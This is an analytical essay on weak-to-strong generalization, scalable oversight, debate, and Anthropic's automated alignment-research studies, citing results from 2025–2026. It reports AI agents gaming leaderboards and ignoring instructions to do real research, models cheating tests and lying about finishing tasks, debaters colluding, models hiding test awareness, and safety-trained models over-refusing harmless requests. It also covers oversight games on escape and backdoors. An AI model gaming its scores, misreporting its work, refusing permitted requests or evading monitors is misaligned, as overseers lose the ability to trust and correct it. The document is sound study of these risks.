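A large pretrained model may already be able to distinguish honest reports from falsified ones. Its weaker supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the model's many distinctions matters. If the labels match the distinction between honest and falsified reports 90% of the time and every other distinction much less often, the model can learn to classify by honesty and correctly judge the reports its supervisor mislabeled.

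Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the training pushed them all to agree. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). They used labels from a model of about 1 billion parameters to train 471 snapshots of two models of about 7 billion, taken at different points in pretraining. Students from the earliest snapshots did not beat their supervisors, but later ones did, and then the gains levelled off.

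Weak supervision might still work for the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which would not start by imitating human text, because a student can get its concepts in other ways. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The student did much better than AlexNet. An AI that had learned about people by observing them might likewise have a good concept of honesty.

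### When the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited data and enough training, a student that learns only to match its labels will match the wrong ones too. In the OpenAI experiments with wide gaps between supervisor and student, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers won't have for superhuman work. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks: the student corrects labels early in training and can lose the gain later.

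The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes also matters. If it mislabels one report in ten at random, no simple rule predicts which, so the student has trouble learning the errors. If it always passes reports that hide bad results in a footnote, the student can easily learn that mistake. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for simple linear models, in which the student filters out the supervisor's noise but can't make up for what the supervisor can't represent.

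In the analysis by Yao and colleagues, the limit on the student's final error includes the term

2φ² ÷ μ²

where φ is the supervisor's systematic bias and μ is how strongly correct training would pull the student towards the right concept. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, but more training on the same supervisor's labels doesn't reduce it at all.

Other theoretical results are more encouraging. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in some simple networks the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth can cut the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student no more capable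 than its teacher can beat it, because limited data prevents the student from reproducing the teacher exactly. The students in both papers fit answers to a fixed set of examples and have no aims of their own.

### Newer methods and the size of the gap

Several recent methods no longer train the student to match the weak model's answers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026, first released October 2025) compares a small model before and after preference training, generates sample answers that favour the words this training made more likely, and trains the larger model on those answers. On two tests of open-ended answers, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average win rate from 35% to 53%. OpenAI's confidence method, which had nearly closed the gap on multiple-choice questions, lowered it from 35% to 25%.

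The same experiments found larger gains when the two models were closer in ability. For example, a 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. This seems to favour bootstrapping in small steps, but the larger supervisor was also better. Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping more cleanly in chess, keeping the first supervisor and the final student the same and putting two intermediate-sized models between them. PGR rose, especially for the largest students. But the extra steps helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

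*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar comparison to RL on verifiable tasks. Researchers run the RL on a small model, where it takes less compute, record which choices the training made more or less likely, and use that record as a reward for the large model's own attempts. This worked better than the same number of steps of ordinary RL on the large model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses the small model's changes only to adjust the size of the large model's own RL updates, so the large model is never trained towards behaviour defined by the small one. Both methods reuse training very directly, but if RL had taught the small model to cheat, they might pass on the cheating along with the skill.

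A supervisor can also help without knowing the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers. The strong model learns to give the same answers without the comments that it would give after reading them.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) found that a reward model's results on familiar data can mislead. Models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters supervised students with 8 billion, which were then tested on the preference dataset they had trained on and on datasets from other sources. Without any added penalty in training, the students averaged 1.0 point below the ceiling on the familiar dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. The paper attributes only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels, because training on correct labels from a single dataset also carried over poorly. Penalizing students for moving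 too far from the pretrained model's internal representations reduced the 1.15 points to 0.23.

PGR can also be misleading when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. One student model in their results had a PGR of over 15 because the ceiling was barely above the supervisor's score and the student happened to beat both. On a different test of chat preferences, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, got a PGR of only 0.23 from earlier methods that they tuned by hand, while AI agents searching for better methods reached 0.97.

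### Knowing what is honest and being honest

A student that judges reports better than its supervisor won't necessarily write honest reports. Nearly all the experiments so far vary the two models' abilities and then ask the student questions, so they are evidence about a strong model's knowledge but not its goals.

Knowledge may be enough if developers want the stronger model only as a judge. Burns and colleagues hope to use weak supervision to build superhuman reward models and safety classifiers, and to use these to align other AI. But the AI in training would then have a reason to look for the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues left it to later work to test whether their reward models would stay accurate when another model optimises against them.

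RL is very different from learning on a fixed set of labels because it searches for the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor rejects 95% of reports with altered figures but only 5% of reports that leave out bad results. If omissions are rare in the training data, nearly all the supervisor's labels are correct, and a student trained on them will probably learn something close to honesty. In RL, the student writes the reports. Once it has tried leaving out a bad result and been rewarded, it will leave out bad results more often, until the supervisor is wrong about most of the reports it judges.

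The rules "be honest" and "do what the supervisor approves" lead to the same behaviour when the supervisor is right, but only the second earns the full reward when the supervisor is wrong. Every supervisor mistake the student finds therefore favours the second rule. A student that works mostly from imitation might still settle on honesty if honesty is the more natural concept for it and training stops early enough. A strongly consequentialist student has less reason to do so because, if it cares about getting approval, an accurate model of the supervisor's blind spots is one of the most useful things it can learn.

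Alignment researchers call a related failure the "human simulator", an AI that reports what a person would say instead of what it believes. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate this risk, because their large models had little practice at predicting small models, while future AI will be very good at predicting people. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes might therefore not hold for human mistakes.

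There is a little evidence from students with conflicting aims. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) trained strong models to be harmless using a weaker model's supervision, and in some runs also trained them towards an aim that conflicted with harmlessness. Most students still did better than their supervisors. But they tended to give up harmlessness in areas where the supervisor knew little, and did so more as the gap in ability grew. The paper calls this deception, though a similar pattern appeared without any conflicting aim, so some of it probably wasn't strategic.

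*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies RL with scarce examples, wrong rewards or stand-ins for the real reward. Llama models reached a perfect training reward sooner than Qwen models but did worse on new problems. Training on written-out reasoning before the RL was necessary for good results. The tasks were mathematics, science and graph problems, so this is again evidence about ability. But it shows that a model can get a perfect training reward without learning what the supervisor meant to teach.

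### Byrnes's objections to AI supervisors

Better training methods would not remove the objections Byrnes raises in *Foom & Doom 2*. He first argues that developers have no suitable supervisor. He considers language models trustworthy enough but doubts they are competent enough to make a huge difference. He also expects a new kind of AI, but doesn't know how to make even a weak version of it trustworthy. The proofs of 2026 weaken the case for doubting language models' competence, although a judgment about another AI's plans is much harder to check than a proof.

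He also expects a trustworthy supervisor to become less trustworthy as it works. If a more capable AI bases its plans on new ideas, the supervisor has to learn those ideas to judge the plans, and learning them may change the supervisor. For example, the AI that reports honestly only because it overestimates its chance of being caught would learn exactly which falsifications go unnoticed if developers had it check a successor's reports.

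Finally, Byrnes doubts that a supervisor can save effort by checking only a small sample of decisions, because each decision depends on knowledge accumulated before it, as with the AI that spent six months planning a company. Suppose a project involves 10,000 decisions and the supervisor picks ten at random. On average, the last of the ten will come about 91% of the way through the project, and the supervisor might have to work through everything before it to understand it.

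This last objection is strongest for an AI that keeps learning as it works. If a model starts each task afresh and writes down its reasoning, the supervisor has much less to reconstruct.

### What debate can and can't fix

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people or weaker AI judge the work of stronger AI. One of the best known is debate, in which two strong AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the hope that competition will bring out information the judge would otherwise miss. For example, if one AI defends a project report and the other attacks it, the attacker can win by pointing to a single altered patient record, which the judge can then look up.

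Debate offers a partial answer to each of Byrnes's objections. The judge has to be trustworthy, but the debaters don't, as long as each wants to win. Developers can use a fresh copy of the judge for every debate, so nothing it learns in one debate affects the next. And if the opposing debater has the same six months of experience as the AI that made the decision, it can tell the judge which parts of that experience matter. But a fresh judge depends heavily on the debaters for this context, so using fresh copies to avoid a corrupted supervisor makes the problem of missing context worse.

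The debaters might also cooperate. An AI that cares only about winning the present debate has no reason to help its opponent, but two copies of an AI with the same long-term goal might both prefer that the judge approve a harmful plan. Debate therefore works best when the debaters have the short-range aims that Carlsmith hopes automated researchers can have. A debater can also build an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. Theorists have found conditions under which some forms of debate remain sound despite such arguments, but real disputes may not meet those conditions, especially when the answer depends on many pieces of evidence that could share an error.

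### Oversight as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees. It used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model got one rating for general ability, based on a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for its skill at overseeing and at defeating oversight.

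The researchers then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI with 400 more points of general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

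A judge picking sides at random would succeed in half of all debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. The rates fall as the gap widens, towards 50% in the case of debate.

The trends within the games are more hopeful. On most of the debate questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers were no better at hiding the flaw, and they won more often only because more of their flawed programs worked.

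Engels and colleagues also calculated when it helps to split a wide gap into several steps, with each AI overseeing the next. Suppose the final AI is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each of those points adds one point of skill at the game. The table compares two games. When both sides are equally able, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in one game and none in the other.

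| Number of steps | Success at every step, with the advantage | Success at every step, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps are much better than one, but the chance of success is still only a third, and further steps reduce it. Without the advantage, every extra step lowers the chance of success. Bootstrapping therefore needs small gaps between generations and forms of oversight that strongly favour the overseer.

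These estimates come from simple games and models that are well out of date. Engels and colleagues varied only ability and told the models to deceive their overseers. An AI that chose when to deceive might wait for a case where its overseer was unusually weak, and a success rate averaged over many games would then overstate how well oversight works.

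## Can a weaker model do the research that aligns a stronger one?

A weaker model might be able to do alignment research on a stronger one even where it would fail as a supervisor. A supervisor has to judge the stronger AI's behaviour case by case, while a researcher can look for a training method that improves the behaviour and use a test to check whether it worked. Anthropic tried this in two studies in 2026, using teams of Claude agents as automated alignment researchers.

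### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the April study, Wen, Leike and colleagues gave the agents the problem of weak-to-strong training. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The student had to learn from the teacher's labels which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers scored the agents' methods by PGR.

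Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to get the PGR of 0.23 mentioned earlier. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each could run experiments, read the others' findings and code, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting point but no set way of working. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

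One of their methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right. It combines the teacher's confidence with the student's preference between the two answers, measured with several differently worded prompts. The student trains on the corrected labels, its better predictions help to correct the labels again, and the cycle repeats. This method scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with them would have. That supports Leike's claim that judging an alignment idea is easier than having one, at least where ideas can be judged mostly by a score.

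The comparison with the human baseline favors the agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and keep whatever did best on the test data, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking lucky results.

A fairer test is whether the methods work on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of them, after the researchers adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse, because it relied on the student's untrained judgment, which was poor for code.

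The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea and suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely. But they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on. Ideas that used RL mostly failed on the small models but might have worked on more capable ones. A search on small models could therefore discard methods that a successor needs.

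Anthropic chose this problem because researchers can measure success with a single number, which is rare in alignment research. If agents found a general weak-to-strong method, developers could use it to train agents for research that can't be scored this way, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be hardest to catch. A method that works on mathematics but fails on code is not yet general enough for that use.

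### Ten alignment failures

The August study moved from labelling answers to changing how models behave. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten common failures and, for each, an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. The agents then worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents survey the published research on the failure.
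2. Five researchers, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each proposes a method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. Monitoring agents compare the paper with the code. They reject methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The researcher trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result on a leaderboard.

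The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the safety gap that the training closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. Making no progress on one of them gives zero, so an agent can't score well by improving on only one benchmark.

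| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false when pressed | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
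| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Does harm for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to a larger model, sometimes from a different developer. The improvement carried over each time. The chosen methods also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the automated audits, which the researchers ran with Petri, an open-source tool.

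The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When a team could see its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Beyond a certain point, higher scores also stopped predicting better audit results. On Petri's deception scale, which runs from 1 to 10 with lower scores better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods for each of two failures, so this is only a hint that gains past the middle of the leaderboard brought no real improvement.

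The tests of power seeking and reward hacking are weak evidence about consequentialism, because the models had only 3 and 2 billion parameters and several of the benchmarks come from text adventure games. A small model can learn to stop choosing the ruthless option in a game even if it never had a plan for the training to remove.

### What the fixes cost

The researchers discarded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the chosen methods lowered scores for following precise instructions on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed the check because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A later version of the paper removes "Reliably" from the title and says that the methods "largely"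 preserve general abilities.

This side effect is awkward for anyone who shares Carlsmith's view that following instructions is the main safeguard. The test covers only instructions that a program can check, so it doesn't show that the models became less willing to accept correction. But while the agents were improving one set of scores, a useful property that those scores didn't measure got worse.

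Two week-long runs on larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, had a similar problem. The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, and improving one rarely harmed another, but a model can look safer by refusing more requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed every check scored 22. The highest-scoring version reached 48 but refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions the researchers rejected, 69 failed for this reason.

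### Twenty-eight people with one try each

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had 2.5 years' experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

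But the people submitted a plan for the study team to carry out and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. This difference matters more than usual because a good idea with one fixable fault can score zero. Every human idea scored zero on three of the seven failures. On deception, the six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, but the best of them came much closer to the agents' result, which Anthropic puts at 20% better than that proposal. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

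Agents scored about the same in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs that didn't. When five agents each started from a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks, they had moved towards the same kind of method after about 20 attempts. But in April, different starting points had helped a lot, perhaps because those agents didn't begin with a shared survey of the literature.

That survey may also explain why the agents invented so little. For reducing sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, which trains the model on its own answers from cases where it did not give in to the user. Improving known techniques is useful, but the bootstrapping plan also depends on automated researchers finding replacements for methods that stop working. Two extra runs were limited to proposals that an AI judge considered surprising. The resulting method for power seeking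 did much better in audits than the ordinary one, but the method for sycophancy did worse.

Winning this contest also doesn't mean that agents can replace a research staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in these studies, says that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

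### Sonnet 5 works on Opus 4.8

In all these experiments, the researcher was far more capable than the model it was improving, but bootstrapping requires a less capable model to improve a more capable one. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version saved partway through training). Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of ability. The checkpoint had received some supervised training that included alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training.

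To keep each trial quick and cheap, the researchers let Sonnet 5 change the training data but not the training method. Petri scored each resulting model on ten kinds of misbehaviour together. The researchers rejected any model that became significantly worse on any one of them, refused more harmless requests, or showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, whereas Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's solution as about 15,000 times more efficient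 than its own procedure.

That figure overstates the achievement. Anthropic's full training has to shape much behaviour that the audit does not measure. The main experiments also kept Petri back as a final test, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so choosing the best of 50 attempts also selects for luck. As a made-up example, if all 50 solutions really closed 60% of the gap and the audit's error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be between 64% and 65%.

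Still, so few examples had a surprisingly large effect. In a separate experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents that could change only the data for ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% for agents that could use any method. A plausible explanation is that the Opus checkpoint could already behave well in most of the audited situations, and the examples only made it do so more consistently. As with the falsified reports in the earlier discussion of bits, it can take very little training to make a model favour one behaviour it already has over another. If this is right, the Opus experiment shows that a weaker model can bring out good conduct that a stronger one has mostly learned. It could be much harder to teach good conduct to a system that never learned it from human text, such as the kind Byrnes expects.

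### How far the result stretches

Two points on the index is a very small gap. Sonnet 5's method may work better than supervision when the gap is larger, because Sonnet 5 didn't have to understand Opus 4.8. It only had to write plausible training data, try it, and keep what scored well. A much weaker model might manage that as long as the scores were accurate. With a wide gap, the audit would probably fail before the researcher did, because it relies on another AI (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main study) to invent the situations and judge the answers. Automating the research therefore shifts the problem of supervising a stronger model to the audit.

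The experiment doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was more consequentialist than Sonnet 5. Both are Claude models, and the index measures only ability. The appendix on these joint audits lists ten kinds of misbehaviour, which only partly match the ten in the main study. The appendix's list includes deception, sycophancy, self-harm, sexual content and child safety, but not power seeking or reward hacking. If Sonnet 5 used the same list, as the appendix implies, the score left out the two failures that would be most informative about a system driven by outcomes.

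A more consequentialist model could also have misled the search. In the earlier example, an AI that reports honestly only because it overestimates its chance of being caught looks the same as one with a penalty for falsifying. If one set of training data produced the false belief and another produced the penalty, both models would pass the audit, and an agent choosing data by audit score would have no reason to prefer the second set.

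The check for signs of test awareness helps only a little, because a model that realizes it is being tested but doesn't say so would pass. On the appendix's scale, a model gets the worst rating if it states, unprompted, that someone is testing it.

The experiment did not test whether the improvement survives later RL. That is a serious omission for developers who plan to do much of their RL after alignment training, because RL quickly overcame the constitution training in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments. A more informative version would start from two copies of one checkpoint, train one at length with RL on verifiable tasks, and have the same agent try to align both. Any difference in the results would then be due to the RL and not to a general difference in ability.

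### Failures that take days to appear

Agents that optimize a score can fix only what somebody has measured. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too rare or minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of AI to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what was known at generation N. This could help with gradual changes. But if generation N+1 is the first strongly consequentialist one, the forecaster will have no earlier case to learn from.

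They also worry that AI will get slower at aligning its successors. Their agents could try so many ideas because each one took only about 30 minutes to train and could be scored quickly on benchmarks. More serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. In the main study, a team of five agents typically tried about 150 methods in a run of up to two days. If every method needed a three-day test and each agent ran one test at a time, 150 methods would take three months. Running all the tests at once would save time, but then no method could build on the results of another.

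Rare failures make this worse. If an AI misbehaves in one long task out of 1,000, developers need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and far more to tell whether a new method has reduced it. Long tasks slow down capabilities research too, but developers can learn from every run whether the AI finished the job, whereas most runs won't contain a rare kind of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability. Developers who rely on bootstrapping would then have to wait longer between generations or move on with less evidence.

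One remedy would be to find short tests that predict the results of long ones, or to train a model to forecast which experiments are worth running. Short tests may work well for failures that are habits, such as flattering the user, because a habit can appear in the first reply. They seem least likely to work for a system that plans over long periods. An AI that would take a reviewer's login only after failing for two weeks to get its project approved would show no sign of this in a half-hour test.

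### Researchers that chase the score

The last danger on Chen and colleagues' list is that the automated researcher cheats. They had AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 methods the agents proposed, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Only one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was a method they report as a success. In April, Wen and colleagues had also caught agents gaming the scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

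A rate of 2.4% is low enough for people to check every case, but it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a researcher more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or select favorable evidence. Such cheating matters more when the research is used to train a successor, because a method that scores well without working would leave the successor misaligned.

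Anthropic has released the code for both studies so others can repeat and extend them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a similar system that the alignment team at Arcadia Impact has since run on three different tasks. Four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours on each task, submitted a couple of hundred results, and saw their scores on a leaderboard.

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training would not remove it. The official test turned out to be too easy for its score to be useful, so the agents built harder tests themselves and used those to find a method that worked. When the team repeated the run, the agents did much the same.

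The least successful task had no clear measure of quality. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing a set position, and another AI graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents had turned to raising their grades. The team then asked for good research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. In a second run, one agent that restarted with a fresh memory went back to collecting real evidence, but it returned to trying to raise its score after it lost first place on the leaderboard.

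This looks more like a response to the instructions and the leaderboard than a lasting preference for high scores, because a restart was enough to interrupt it. The team also suspects that setting the conclusion in advance encouraged the agents to cut corners. But a developer who relies on such agents has the same problem whatever the cause.

The team found the runs hard to judge even afterwards, and the agents' descriptions of their work became steadily harder to understand as a run went on. The most useful check was to pause a copy of an agent partway through and ask it what it was trying to do, although it could lie. On the third task, teaching a model made-up concepts, the researcher in charge thought every agent had done valuable work, but these interviews revealed several minor instances of cheating. The team had dismissed the second blog-post run entirely, but found stretches of real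 research in it through the interviews.

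## Can people tell in time whether alignment has carried over?

An automated researcher can mislead the people who rely on it without cheating. In their criticism of bootstrapping, Bowkis and colleagues worry that everyone will do honest research, conclude that the next agent is safe, and be wrong. They leave aside sabotage by an agent. They also leave aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because developers would then at least know they had failed.

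### From honest research to a wrong conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before deploying a new agent, developers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the agent is not scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Making the assessment involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The work will therefore contain errors that people miss, whether humans or AIs do it.
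3. When AIs do the work, its errors are likely to be harder to spot.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the first sign of one may be a misaligned AI already in use.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time. Training them on human approval won't achieve this, because people approve of some wrong answers.

If the new agent will also do alignment research, developers must judge whether they'll be able to check that research well enough to assess the new agent's successor.

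The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how. Judging what an experiment on one system implies about another is much harder, and scientists have sometimes misjudged evidence for decades. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

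Developers face this difficulty when they interpret their measurements. They can't measure whether a powerful AI would betray them, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal. Anyone who applies results from mildly consequentialist models to a strongly consequentialist one makes this kind of judgement. Developers also have to combine many uncertain results into a single estimate, which is another fuzzy task.

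The paper gives reasons to expect undetected errors but doesn't measure how often they survive review. It cites bad behaviour in models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these cases. The August study of automated researchers is a closer example of an undetected error, because its check on side effects missed a real fall in instruction-following. That error was mild, and the team reported it.

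### Why an AI's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons, and training pressure seems the most important. Developers train research agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors at first and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, reviewers will notice none of the ten that remain. The research is now much better, but a clean review no longer means it has no errors.

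Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A reviewer who saw the name could easily fix this. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and few reviewers would check whether such clues reveal that something is a test.

Another reason is that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors. They can also produce far more research than people can, which forces reviewers to hurry and makes it harder to see which results depend on the same assumption. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that no human can follow, in which case reviewers could miss a mistake however long they looked.

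The errors would spread further if agents invented the measures of success as well as trying to improve their scores on them. People invented PGR, but if an agent invented a replacement with a hidden flaw, all the research that used it to choose methods would inherit the flaw.

None of this requires the research agents to be consequentialist or have goals of their own. An assessment could therefore be wrong about a consequentialist successor even if every system that worked on the assessment was harmless.

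### Five tests with one flaw

Suppose developers give a new model five tests, each of which catches a misaligned model 80% of the time when it works properly. If the tests fail independently, a misaligned model passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that blinds them all. The probability is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.10

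which is more than 300 times higher.

For example, suppose the developers first thought there was a 20% chance that the model was misaligned, and that aligned models always pass.

| Tests the model has passed | Chance it is misaligned if the tests are independent | Chance it is misaligned if they may share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Five | 0.008% | 2.4% |
| Ten of the same kind | 0.000003% | 2.4% |
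| Five, and one that can't share the flaw | 0.002% | 0.5% |

If the tests may share a flaw, five more of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one test of a different kind cuts it to about a fifth. In practice, nobody knows how likely a shared flaw is, so the developers can't put the right number into the formula.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the "persona selection model", the theory that a language model learns to play many characters in pretraining and that later training selects one of them. The theory may describe present models well. But if the successor gets its aims mainly from RL that rewards success, all ten papers could be wrong about it at once, after their agreement had made the developers more confident.

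Correlations can also change suddenly. If an agent learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Developers could make the evidence easier to combine by having an agent pick out a few key papers, but they would then depend on that agent's judgement of which papers matter. Safety engineers in other fields already map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and these maps may help where people know the dependencies.

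### Two ways to train better judges

Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't. For example, if they want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This might teach it a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests all miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent can get every prediction right without learning to detect that kind. To find out whether the training had worked, developers would need either a good theory of how training generalises or a reliable way to judge the new experiments, which they didn't have to begin with.

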